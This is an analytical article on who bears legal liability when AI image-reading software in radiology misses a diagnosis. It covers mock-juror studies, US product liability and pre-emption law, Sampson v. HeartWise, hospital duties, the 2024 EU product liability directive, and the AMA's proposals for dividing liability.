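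Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 physicians at German academic hospitals. The physicians matter because German courts rely heavily on experts whom the court itself appoints, so doctors there often come close to deciding whether a colleague was negligent. The table gives the average ratings. (The paper prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint.)

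| AI advice and physician's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

Every group gave its lowest rating to a physician who rejected advice to give standard care. The nearest equivalent in radiology is rejecting a correct flag on a bleed that any competent radiologist would have reported. When the advice was nonstandard, accepting or rejecting it made little difference to the rating. The German physicians were more lenient than either group of laypeople, and rated accepting the nonstandard dose as highly as accepting the standard one.

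Tacconelli and colleagues present the American results as a replication. The effect is in the same direction as in the earlier experiment, but much smaller. The gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice was 1.90 points in 2020 and 0.71 in 2023. People may have become less impressed by AI in between, but the later experiment also worded its question differently, so comparing the two figures does not reliably show how opinion changed.

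These ratings have the same design limitation as Bernstein's. Because the patient always suffered harm, the AI's advice was wrong whenever the physician accepted it and right whenever the physician rejected it. Participants may therefore have blamed the physician for ignoring good advice rather than for ignoring a machine. Jurors might judge a radiologist just as harshly for overruling a colleague's correct second opinion. A version of the study in which a human colleague gave the same advice would show how much the AI itself affects the ratings.

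Two older studies concern simpler decision aids. Hal Arkes, Victoria Shaffer and Mitchell Medow sent a DVD of a realistic malpractice trial to 1,000 adults eligible for jury service, and 655 returned usable answers. The doctor in the film had to decide whether to operate for suspected appendicitis, and in some versions he used the Alvarado score, which turns a patient's symptoms into a number. *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?* (2006), a conference report, said that jurors were significantly more likely to find a breach when the doctor had used the score, obtained a high result and ignored it. *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid* (2008), the published article, concluded that using the aid had no influence on the verdict. Both reported that jurors who found a breach wanted to punish the doctor more harshly for defying the aid. Malpractice damages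 are normally meant to compensate, not to punish, but jurors can do some of both when they set damages for pain and suffering.

The other study, *Physician evaluation following medical errors* (Pezzo, 2006), had 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates judge doctors whose patients had fared badly. Participants blamed doctors who had agreed with a computer aid, or had followed it against their own opinion, less than doctors without one. They blamed doctors who had defied the aid about as much as doctors without one. In Bernstein's study, by contrast, agreeing with the AI did not help the radiologist and disagreeing hurt. In both studies, participants judged a doctor who went along with the computer more favorably than one who didn't. But the results differ on how a doctor with no computer compares with these two, so the evidence that AI raises a radiologist's overall legal risk is weaker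 than the evidence that defying it is risky.

### Does the blame move to the doctor?

In a March 2025 JAMA Health Forum brief, Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers describe physicians' position as "no-win" and argue that AI is "shifting liability onto physicians", as Patil put it in McCombs School of Business' *Who's to Blame When AI Makes a Medical Error?* (2025). They reason that hospitals are adopting AI faster than legislators can make rules for it, so liability will depend on whom society considers at fault. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), they cite research in which people consistently saw physicians as the most liable party, ahead of hospitals, AI vendors and regulators.

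Physicians seem to expect to be held responsible. The title of *It's still 100% on me* (2026) quotes a physician interviewed for the study, and other interviewees worried about how an AI recommendation would be treated in a malpractice case. In surveys summarised in *From Assistance to Autonomy*, the public mostly holds physicians responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, while physicians more often name developers and institutions.

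Liability has shifted onto radiologists only if jurors blame them more when they use AI than when they don't, which is different from blaming them more than any other party. In Bernstein's experiment, this happened when the radiologist rejected a correct AI flag. When the radiologist and the AI both missed the finding, participants judged the radiologist no more or less harshly than when no AI was used, so the AI's mistake did not clearly reduce the radiologist's blame. Participants could only say whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and could not assign blame to the hospital or the software's maker.

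In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 Americans cases of harm involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping and a deletion of business data, and asked them to split 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. Of the 190 participants who passed a check on both their cases, 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked for a new split.

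Three participants, for example, had each assigned 10% of the fault for leaking a manuscript to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. If the company is responsible for its product, it should take on the AI's 15%, for a total of 55%. One participant divided the fault this way. Another raised the other shares in proportion, giving the company 47% and the user 41%. The third cut the company's share to 30% and raised the user's to 45% and the victim's to 25%.

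In 73% of the divisions that had blamed the AI, the company ended with clearly less than its own share plus the AI's. But much of this was scaling up of the second kind, as the company fell short even of its scaled-up share in only 27%. So people do not reliably treat the company as answerable for its AI, and a minority move the blame elsewhere.

The radiologist corresponds to the user in these cases, and might well be assigned some of the AI's share of the blame. The comparison is rough because none of the four cases involved a scan, and because jurors expect more of a specialist than of an ordinary user. Jurors are also much less likely to blame a patient who simply had a scan than a victim who failed to check a suspicious phone call.

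### From vignettes to verdicts

Participants were randomly assigned to versions of the case, so apart from chance, only the fact that was varied can explain differences between the versions. Random assignment does not make the overall percentages a reliable guide to trial outcomes. In the study, 56% of participants would hold a radiologist without AI liable for a missed bleed, but this does not mean patients will win 56% of such trials. Participants read a short story in which the bleed was certainly there and harm certainly followed, while the defence in a real case could contest either point.

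Real jurors also decide together. Suppose each of 12 jurors independently leans towards the patient with the probability found in the follow-up experiment. At least seven would then start on the patient's side in 94% of juries after a single read and 47% after a double read. If juries tend to follow their initial majority, deliberation would widen the difference from 22 percentage points between individuals to 47 between juries. Deliberation could also shrink the difference if one juror persuaded the others by pointing out that the double reader had missed the bleed twice.

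Opposing experts would probably weaken the effects. In the experiments, the flag was almost the only evidence participants had. At a trial, jurors would spend days hearing radiologists argue about the scan, and the AI's result would be one piece of evidence among many. The filmed trial, the most realistic of these studies, found no effect on verdicts in its final report, though its decision aid was a simple score from years before modern AI. Tobia and colleagues suggest that jurors might instead side with whichever expert favours the AI, which would strengthen the effect.

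Jurors at a trial usually see the image as well. Leonard Berlin, quoted in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, observed that once someone has pointed out an abnormality and laypeople can see it, it is hard to convince them that a trained radiologist should be excused for missing it. A coloured patch pointing out the bleed might make the radiologist's rejection of the AI's flag look worse than any written description could. Alternatively, the bleed might look so obvious that jurors would find against the radiologist with or without AI.

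At a real trial, the judge's instructions would be fuller than the short statement of duty that Bernstein's participants received, and might tell jurors to disregard the outcome. The radiology experiments also cover only missed disease, not cases in which a radiologist followed a false flag and sent a healthy patient for surgery. According to AJMC, a double read might not help a radiologist when the AI misses the disease too. The results apply mainly to the United States. In England, a judge usually decides negligence cases alone and gives reasons, so a judge who credited the second reading would have to explain why it made the report competent.

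The experiments are still better than guesswork for a lawyer deciding whether to settle, because both sides bargain over what a jury would probably do. Sheppard told Penn State that hospitals could use such results when they choose software, set a workflow or consider a settlement. But a hospital that adopts double reading because of these results would face another difference between the vignette and a trial. Participants were told as fact that the radiologist had read the scan before seeing the AI's result. A plaintiff's lawyer would dispute this, and without a time-stamped record of that first opinion, the jury would have only the radiologist's word.

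## Can the software's maker or the hospital be held liable?

Bernstein's mock jurors could blame only the radiologist, but a real patient can also sue the company that made the software and the hospital that installed it. Sometimes those are the only claims left. Suppose the software and the radiologist both missed the crescent of blood on the scan of the man who fell, and he was left disabled. If a competent radiologist could also have missed it, the man's malpractice claim against the radiologist fails. He then has possible claims only against the hospital and the maker, whose software missed the kind of bleed it was sold to find.

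In American law he could claim that the software's design was defective, that the maker failed to warn of its limits, or that the maker was negligent. Claims about design and warnings belong to product liability, which courts expanded in the 1960s because injured consumers so often failed to prove that a manufacturer had been careless. A seller of an unreasonably dangerous product can be liable even after taking "all possible care". (Product liability also covers manufacturing defects, in which one item departs from its intended design. These seldom matter for software, because every copy is the same.)

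### Is the software a product?

American courts have hesitated to call software a product. In *Are Current Tort Liability Doctrines Adequate for Addressing Injury Caused by AI?*, Sullivan and Schweikart (2019) explain the usual reasoning, which is that software gives doctors information or analysis, but the doctor makes the final decision about care. On this view, a patient could sue over a faulty scanner but not over a program that misreads its images. Hogan Lovells finds that courts are still reluctant in current cases, especially when standalone software only advises. Plaintiffs increasingly argue that software is a product if it is embedded in a device or if its maker markets it as influencing clinical outcomes.

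The courts' reasoning seems weaker for image-reading software than for an electronic textbook. A textbook gives every reader the same information, whereas the software examines one patient's scan and reports a result. The FDA also regulates it as a medical device. Evans and Pasquale, in *Product Liability Suits for FDA-Regulated AI/ML Software*, argue that such regulation seems to give software the status of a medical product. State courts do not have to adopt a federal agency's categories, but a judge who ruled that the software is not a product would have to explain why, given that it needs permission to be sold as a device.

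Harned and colleagues argued that machine vision could reduce physicians' liability. They also asked whether courts would soon treat it as a product, and how that might affect what manufacturers develop and how they market it. If advice to doctors is not a product, a maker has reason to sell its software separately from the scanner, call it an aid and leave every diagnosis to the radiologist. A maker that advertises software able to read images on its own gives up much of this defence.

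### Proving a defect in software that errs at a known rate

Even if the software is a product, one miss does not prove it defective. The software in the example misses five of every 50 bleeds when it works as designed and advertised.

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, makes it hard to prove that a prescription drug or device is defectively designed. As Sullivan and Schweikart explain, the design is defective only if the foreseeable risks so outweigh the benefits that reasonable providers would not prescribe the product to "any class of patients". Software that catches 45 of 50 bleeds is clearly not defective under this test. Neither is software that works well on adults and badly on children, because adults are a class of patients.

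Some courts ask instead whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Health Care* (Griffin, 2021) includes bad data and discrimination among the foreseeable risks of a medical AI's design, so one alternative might be a network trained on more children's scans. A simpler alternative is to lower the threshold for flagging a scan. Suppose this would have raised sensitivity from 90% to 94% and cut specificity from 95% to 90%. In 1,000 head CTs, the software would have caught two more bleeds and raised about 47 more false alarms. Reasonable designers could disagree about whether that is an improvement.

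If the proposed alternative is a different threshold, it is easy to check whether it would have flagged the patient's scan, because the software already computed a score for it. A retrained network can also be tested on the scan, but the result can easily mislead. Suppose the maker could have sold a second version that also misses 10% of bleeds, and that the two versions' errors are independent. Nine in ten patients injured by the first version's misses could point to the second as an alternative that would have found their bleed, even though neither version is better overall. To prove a defect, a patient needs evidence that the alternative makes fewer errors overall. The patient must also show that the radiologist would have acted on the flag, and radiologists reject many flags.

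### Warning the doctor instead of the patient

A plaintiff may do better to argue that the maker did not disclose a weakness. For example, the instructions might not mention that the software often misses thin collections of blood, or that the company tested it on very few children.

Under the learned intermediary rule, the maker of a prescription drug or medical device meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who can weigh the risks and benefits for the particular patient. The patient can still sue if the maker did not adequately warn doctors, and the rule is not a defense to a claim of defective design. Sullivan and Schweikart's conclusion that an injured patient cannot sue the manufacturer directly therefore goes further than the rule they describe.

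These claims usually fail because the patient cannot prove that a better warning would have changed the outcome. The radiologist is the obvious witness. A radiologist who testifies that they would have looked harder had they known the software misses thin bleeds helps the patient's case against the maker, but also admits to relying on the absence of a flag. If the radiologist instead claims to read every scan with full care whatever the software shows, no warning could have improved the reading, and the claim against the maker fails.

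It is also hard to say what an adequate warning would contain. Hogan Lovells points out that developers have to disclose uncertainty and known failures without overstating the risks or making the product useless. A radiologist would learn much more from the sensitivity for each type of bleed, and the false discovery rate at several levels of prevalence, than from "may miss haemorrhage", which is true of every product on the market.

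The learned intermediary rule assumes that a doctor chooses a product for a patient. Triage software runs on every head CT the hospital sends to it, so no doctor chooses it for a particular patient, and the people who read its instructions may have been on the purchasing committee. When software like Vara's reports normal mammograms on its own, there is no radiologist to warn. The *Restatement* requires the maker to warn the patient when the maker has reason to know that providers will not be in a position to reduce the risk.

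Harned and colleagues also considered how makers might use the learned intermediary defence in machine-vision cases, and how the rule was likely to affect the technology's design and deployment. A maker that wants the defence has reason to keep a doctor in the process, even if the software would do as well alone, and to tell that doctor a good deal about the software's errors, since the defence depends on an adequate warning. At least one company, Digital Diagnostics, has instead accepted liability for injuries caused by its software, which detects diabetic eye disease, and carries malpractice insurance for it.

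### Negligence and *Sampson v. HeartWise*

A patient can sue the maker for negligence even if the software is not a product. The patient must show that the maker failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by training the network on scans from a single hospital or ignoring reports of missed bleeds. He must also show that the software would have flagged his scan if the maker had taken that care. The maker holds most of the evidence. It may argue that it owed the patient no duty, because diagnosis was the doctor's job.

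That argument succeeded in the Alabama Supreme Court in May 2023, in a case about heart screening. According to the opinion, available in Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, HeartWise, a company in Austin, Texas, licensed a screening programme to Isaac Health, a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, which belonged to two family doctors, William Nixon and Jeffrey Saylor. Clinic staff gave patients up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to Austin. HeartWise employees entered them into its software, which labelled each result "normal" or "abnormal" according to built-in protocols. No doctor reviewed the report before it went back to the clinic.

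Joshua Sampson was 29 when he took the tests in August 2015. His father had died of a congenital heart defect the previous December, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. The clinic's sonographer measured Sampson's left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, and the software labelled the measurements normal. Saylor believed that the ultrasound images never went to HeartWise, and testified that no one interpreted them before Sampson died. In September a nurse practitioner advised Sampson to lose weight, exercise and give up tobacco, but otherwise gave him "a clean bill of health", according to his mother. He collapsed and died on 5 October. An autopsy found hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital disease that thickens the heart muscle.

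His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued for wrongful death. The trial judge granted every defendant summary judgment, meaning judgment without a trial. The Supreme Court reversed about half of that ruling.

| Defendant | Negligence | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| HeartWise | Claim failed | Claim revived |
| Isaac Health | Claim revived | Claim failed |
| Drs Nixon and Saylor | Claim revived | Not alleged |

The justices revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors because these defendants had never asked for summary judgment on them. The justices did not consider whether the claims had merit.

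The fraud claims concerned advertising, such as a HeartWise brochure that promised to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis". Sampson's mother testified that the family had looked at the company's website before booking, and the justices held that a jury could find Sampson had relied on it. They did not decide whether the advertising was false or caused his death, because HeartWise had not raised those points in the lower court. The claim against the clinic rested on a sign and brochures in its waiting room. It failed because Sampson saw them only after arriving for his appointment, and there was no evidence that he would have left if they had not been there.

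On negligence, HeartWise relied on its licence agreement with the clinic. Clause 2.1 made HeartWise responsible for processing patient reports, and clause 2.4 gave the clinic "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". Under clause 7.6, the agreement did not restrict the clinic's ordinary practice of medicine. Alicia Sampson replied that a mistake in a report could foreseeably injure a patient. She compared HeartWise to a vending-machine distributor in an earlier Alabama case, which owed a duty to a child electrocuted by a machine in a motel.

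The justices agreed that a mistake in the report could foreseeably injure a patient, but held that HeartWise was responsible only for entering the data correctly and "having accurate protocols in its proprietary software". Alicia Sampson had alleged no failure in either. Her claim was that someone had misread the tests, missed the disease and failed to refer her husband to a cardiologist, which was the doctors' work. Her own cardiology expert said that the programme suited people in their fifties, and blamed the clinic for using it on a 29-year-old. On appeal she argued that HeartWise had designed the programme negligently, but she had not alleged this in her complaint and her experts had not testified to it. The justices added that her allegations described medical care. In Alabama such claims come under a malpractice statute, which she had conceded did not apply to HeartWise.

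*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the developer escaped liability because its licence left final decisions to doctors. This account is incomplete because the fraud claim against HeartWise went back to the trial court. Hogan Lovells more carefully limits the point to negligence and suggests that such contract terms may be a useful defence for AI developers.

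Either may be liable. The reasoning in *Sampson* covers less of image reading than it first appears to, because HeartWise apparently never received the images, whereas software that looks for bleeding analyses the scan itself. If that software misses an obvious bleed, the error is in its own calculations, which are close to the "protocols" that the justices made HeartWise's responsibility. A patient who alleges this and supports it with expert testimony is making a claim that Alicia Sampson did not make. A clause like 2.4 would help the developer answer a complaint that it should have diagnosed the patient, but it's harder to see how it could excuse a bad algorithm, particularly against a patient who never signed the licence. The justices did not decide any question of product liability, which Sampson had not pleaded.

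Patients will seldom be able to bring the fraud claim in radiology, because makers mostly advertise to hospitals and a patient who never saw the advertising cannot have relied on it. Companies that sell AI-assisted scans directly to the public are more likely to face the claim.

### Federal pre-emption

A maker may defeat all these claims by arguing pre-emption, the rule that federal law displaces conflicting state law. A federal statute forbids states to impose requirements on a medical device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Damages can count as a state requirement, because they penalise the maker for not designing or labelling the device differently. Whether the statute applies depends largely on how the FDA authorised the device.

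| Route to market | What the maker must show | Can a patient sue under state law? |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | The device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale | Generally yes |
| De Novo classification | A new type of low- or moderate-risk device is safe and effective under suitable controls | Unsettled |
| Premarket approval | Scientific evidence shows that a device, usually high-risk, is safe and effective | Mostly no |

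In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court let a patient sue over a pacemaker that had 510(k) clearance, because that process examines equivalence, not safety. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it barred claims over a catheter with premarket approval that had ruptured in a patient's artery. Winston & Strawn's *District Court Recognizes Loper Bright Does Not Undermine Basis for Express Preemption* explains that the Court treated negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty all as state "requirements". In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of statutes, but a district court has since held that this does not weaken the preemption defence.

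Nearly all AI devices have come to market through 510(k), so pre-emption protects few makers of current image-reading software. It probably did protect the maker of the first mammography CAD product, which received FDA premarket approval in 1998.

The law on pre-emption for De Novo devices is still developing. According to FMG Law's *A De Novo Look at the FDA's De Novo Classification Process*, federal courts in *Tuttle* (2021) and *Desch* declined to find pre-emption at an early stage of each case. In *Dickson v. Dexcom* (2024), which concerned a glucose monitor, the court did find pre-emption. According to the Drug & Device Law Blog (2024), the court reasoned that the FDA's "special controls" for this type of device were specific enough to count as federal requirements.

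That reasoning could matter a good deal in radiology. The FDA created its class for triage software in 2018, when it reviewed a stroke product through the De Novo process, and the special controls it set then also bind later products that enter the class through 510(k). If other courts follow *Dickson*, the makers of those later products may claim the same protection. Patients would answer that *Lohr* allows suits over 510(k) devices, but the requirements in *Lohr* were general and did not concern a particular device.

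Even premarket approval does not bar every claim. *Riegel* allows states to award damages for violations of the FDA's own rules, for instance if a maker changed its algorithm without a required approval. *DiToto Is a Total Mess*, by defence lawyers at Reed Smith, attacks a 2026 decision that repeated this. Few claims survive on this basis. In November 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York recommended dismissing most of the claims against the maker of a cochlear implant, according to Faegre Drinker's *NY Federal Court Ruling Strengthens FDA Preemption for Class III Device Manufacturers* (2025).

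### The hospital

A hospital is liable for its employees' negligence at work, however careful the hospital itself was. Many hospital doctors are independent contractors, but a patient injured by one can still try to hold the hospital liable by showing that it presented the doctor as its own and that the patient reasonably relied on this. Either way, the patient has to prove that a person was negligent. If the radiologist met the standard of care, the hospital is not liable on this ground for what the software missed, because software is not an employee.

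The hospital can also be negligent in its own right. It must take care in hiring, training and supervising staff and in maintaining equipment, and it must check doctors' competence before admitting them to its staff and periodically afterwards. A patient might argue that the hospital should similarly check software that does part of the reading. No reported decision appears to have applied these duties to AI.

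The nearest precedent is *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital* (1996), in which the New Mexico Court of Appeals refused to hold a hospital strictly liable for a badly designed jaw implant that a doctor had chosen. The judges left open whether the hospital should have investigated the implant, but they worried that such investigations would be expensive and might only duplicate the FDA's work with far less data.

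That is a good reason not to make every hospital repeat a maker's clinical trial, but it doesn't justify excusing a hospital from finding out how the software performs on its own patients and scanners, which the FDA has not tested. Before buying a product, the hospital can check that the authorisation covers its patients, then run the software on old scans with known outcomes. Once the software is in use, the hospital can count the bleeds that radiologists reported but the software did not flag, and restart the count after each update.

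Suppose the maker advertises a sensitivity of 90%, and the hospital finds that the software missed ten of the last 50 bleeds. If the true sensitivity were 90%, ten or more misses would occur only about one time in 40, so the hospital should investigate. But if the sensitivity had fallen to 80%, doubling the miss rate, ten or more misses in 50 would occur only 56% of the time, so a hospital that checked only once could easily overlook the decline.

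Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor the software, because it is a "black box" whose flaws are hard to identify. Flaws in such software are hard to explain, but they can be detected by counting how often its results disagree with the hospital's final reports. The maker cannot do this without access to those reports. A patient would still have to prove that proper monitoring would have led the hospital to change the software or its settings in time, and that the change would have prevented the miss.

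A patient may find it easier to prove that the hospital set up the system badly. If a correct flag appeared only after the radiologist had dictated the report, the patient can blame whoever arranged the workflow, without showing any defect in the software. A hospital that set the threshold too high, or gave its radiologists more scans than they could read carefully, could face the same kind of claim.

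### The European Union's new directive

Patients in the European Union will soon face fewer obstacles in claims against the maker. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and expressly counts software as a product. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small Austrian businesses, explains that this includes AI systems and cloud software. The maker is liable, even if it was not at fault, when the product was defective and the defect caused the injury. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

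The directive also makes a patient's claim easier to prove. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), courts can order a company to disclose evidence and to present it in a form that is easy to understand. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect, the causal link or both. The patient does not have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is difficult, but he must still show that the defect or causal link he wants presumed is likely. The maker can rebut the presumption.

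The new rules don't settle what counts as a defect in software that errs at a known rate. Nobody is entitled to expect software to catch every bleed, and a maker that published a sensitivity of 90% will argue that the public could expect no better. The rules should help most when the software performs worse than its maker stated, or when the maker refuses to disclose its test results. A 2015 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice may also help. The court held that a pacemaker can count as defective if its model has an abnormally high risk of failure, without proof that the patient's own device was faulty. An abnormally high miss rate might therefore prove that the software was defective, but not that the defect caused the miss in a particular case.

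The directive applies to products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. Reed Smith notes that this date is a recent correction, and the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* still gives the original wording, "after 9 December". Older software can also come under the new law, because an update or continuous learning that substantially modifies a product counts as a new release, as DataGuidance explains. Most scans that radiologists have already read will stay under the old rules.

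Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and several will probably be late. Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. Austria's justice ministry produced a draft that month, but Januschewsky found no government bill before parliament on 4 December. Northern Ireland must also implement the directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*, but England does not have to.

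If a state misses the deadline, a patient there cannot sue a private company directly under the directive. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the patient may have a claim against the state for the delay.

Some differences will remain after every state has acted. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make the presumptions easier to obtain. States can also decide whether to keep a defence for defects that no one could have discovered when the product was released. Finland will continue to exclude this defence, and Germany will keep it, except for genetic engineering. The defence could help the maker of a neural network with an unsuspected blind spot, although a court might find that more testing would have revealed it.

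The directive does not cover a radiologist's or hospital's carelessness in using the software, which national law still governs. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive to make fault-based claims easier, including those against users of AI. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). In a parliamentary debate in October 2026, Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the Socialist member Brando Benifei about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the many parties behind an AI system. In radiology those parties can include the developer, the company whose platform delivers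 the flags and the hospital that sets the threshold.

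## How do reformers propose to divide the liability?

Suppose a hospital requires its radiologists to read scans in the order set by triage software. A man who has fallen has a head CT at 2 p.m. The software misses a thin crescent of blood and ranks the scan as routine, so the radiologist doesn't open it until 7 p.m. The radiologist sees the blood at once and phones the emergency department. Surgeons operate that evening, but the man has a permanent disability that an afternoon operation would probably have prevented. His losses come to $2 million.

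Under present law, the patient may well recover nothing. The radiologist read the scan correctly and in the order the hospital had set. The patient would have to prove that the hospital chose, set up or monitored the product carelessly, or that the software was defective, and a single miss would not be enough to prove either. Brian Sheppard, the law professor who worked on the mock-juror experiments, told AJMC (2026) that software companies typically have little exposure, which leaves individual practitioners "holding the bag". Here the radiologist would probably not be liable either, so the patient would bear the loss.

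### The American Medical Association's framework

The American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest association of physicians, published a framework for such cases on 29 October 2026. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that it gives physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI distinct responsibilities. The AMA argues that physicians should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of its development and deployment is outside their control. The framework builds on the AMA's recent guidance about how organisations should govern clinical AI, according to Muoio (2026), in *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*

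Two weeks later the AMA adopted a policy that, as Bettelheim describes it, calls for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance. Hospitals, insurers and vendors that require a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors that result. Patients would bring claims against the manufacturer or vendor, and possibly the health system, instead of suing the physician for malpractice.

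An earlier AMA policy, quoted in Nashville Medical News' *AMA advances new principles to put AI into practice*, stated that whoever mandates the use of AI "must be assigned all applicable liability". In its 2023 principles, the AMA also sought to limit physicians' liability for AI.

Triage is the AMA's best example. The experts Bettelheim cites worry that software could misjudge how severe a case is without the attending doctor's knowledge, and a radiologist can't correct the ranking of a scan that nobody has opened. But the shield would do little in this case beyond sparing the radiologist a lawsuit, because negligence law already excuses a radiologist who could not have known about the error.

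The protection in the AMA's policy matters more if the radiologist was careless. Suppose the emergency physician phoned at three to say the man was getting worse, and the radiologist trusted the software's ranking and let the scan wait. A jury could easily find that negligent. The policy would still give the radiologist a defence if this counted as using the software "as intended".

The maker has a good deal of control over what counts as intended use, because it writes the instructions. Hogan Lovells advises AI companies to make clear in marketing and training that their tools supplement independent medical judgment and do not replace it. Following this advice strengthens the maker's own defence and narrows the use that the shield would cover. A maker could instruct radiologists to open every unflagged head CT within 30 minutes, which many departments could not do, and almost no one would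 then be using the product as intended. Legislators could prevent this by defining intended use as what a competent radiologist would consider proper. But that is close to the existing standard of care, and the parties would need the same expert witnesses to argue about it.

Making the hospital liable for a tool it requires is more promising, because the hospital chose the product and decides how many radiologists are on duty to read unflagged scans. But if "applicable" in the older policy means the liability that existing law would impose on someone, there may be no liability to transfer to the hospital. To help the man, a statute would have to make the hospital pay when a required tool errs, whether or not anyone was careless.

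A hospital might also try to avoid liability by calling the software optional. That label would be artificial for triage software, which reorders the list of scans before the radiologist starts reading. A sensible statute would treat a tool as required if it acts before the physician can decline it.

### Whether a shield leaves anyone to pay

Patients' lawyers object that the shield removes the defendant most likely to be insured. American physicians commonly carry malpractice cover of $1 million per claim. The maker may be a start-up with few assets besides its software, or a foreign company against which an American judgment is hard to enforce. A public hospital may have immunity or a statutory limit on damages.

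The rules for sharing fault can make this worse. In many states a defendant pays only its own share of the damages, and in some the jury can assign a share to someone the patient cannot sue. Suppose that in the version with the phone call, a jury puts 30% of the fault on the radiologist, 30% on the hospital and 40% on the maker, which is insolvent. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the patient could lose the maker's 40%.

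| Rule | What the man collects |
|---|---|
| No shield, each defendant pays its own share | $1.2 million |
| Shield, and the radiologist's share disappears | $0.6 million |
| Shield, and the others absorb the radiologist's share in proportion | about $0.86 million |
| Shield, the radiologist's share disappears, but the maker has insurance | $1.4 million |
| Shield, and the hospital pays in full because it required the tool | $2.0 million |

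So the shield could halve the man's compensation or leave him better off, depending on what else legislators enact. The danger is that they will pass the shield, which a well-organised profession supports, without the insurance requirement or the rule about required tools.

Compulsory insurance ensures that a software maker found liable can pay damages, but the patient must still establish that liability. If a court finds no defect in the software, the maker's insurer owes the patient nothing.

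It is also hard to say how much insurance is "adequate", because one fault can affect every customer at once. Suppose an update raises a product's miss rate from 10% to 20% at 400 hospitals that each scan 50 patients with bleeds a year. That would cause 2,000 extra misses a year. If only one in 50 led to a successful claim for $1 million, the maker would owe $40 million. A $10 million policy, though ample for a single claim, would cover only ten of those 40.

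Hospitals and device makers have resisted some of the duties that the AMA would give them. Hospitals want vendors to monitor the software. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk, according to Bettelheim. That objection is reasonable for low-risk products, but a triage tool that misses a brain bleed is not low-risk. If the hospital leaves monitoring to the vendor and the vendor does little of it, nobody will notice that the software has begun to rank more bleeds as routine. The AMA's disclosure rule would also cover AI that the FDA does not oversee because the software is not a medical device.

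Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. If he is right, judges are already doing what the AMA is asking for. He may be right about AI in general, but there are too few reported decisions on medical AI to show that the same is true in medicine.

### Contracts that send the bill back

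The AMA also objects to vendors' indemnification clauses, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. An indemnification clause is a promise by one party to a contract to cover the other's losses. If the hospital has promised to indemnify the maker against all claims from clinical use, and the man wins $800,000 from the maker, the maker can recover it from the hospital. The man, who never signed the contract, keeps his money, but the maker has lost nothing and so has less reason to fix the software.

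Hospitals can ask vendors to indemnify them. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* notes that vendors may resist a broad indemnity, especially where they use a customer's data to improve models for other clients. The law firm recommends that indemnity clauses expressly address claims about algorithmic bias. If the software missed more bleeds in elderly patients, for example, and the contract did not mention bias, the hospital and the vendor would have to argue over who should pay.

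Letting the parties divide the liability themselves has some merit. The hospital controls the threshold and the staffing, and a vendor that charges $50,000 a year can hardly promise to cover every injury. A large hospital system can also demand a lower price in return for taking the risk. But a small radiology practice usually has to accept the vendor's standard contract, and a radiologist employed by the hospital has no say in it. A narrower ban that only stopped a maker from passing on losses caused by its own algorithm, its own updates or false claims about its tests would address most of the AMA's complaint and leave the parties free to divide the rest.

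### What insurance covers

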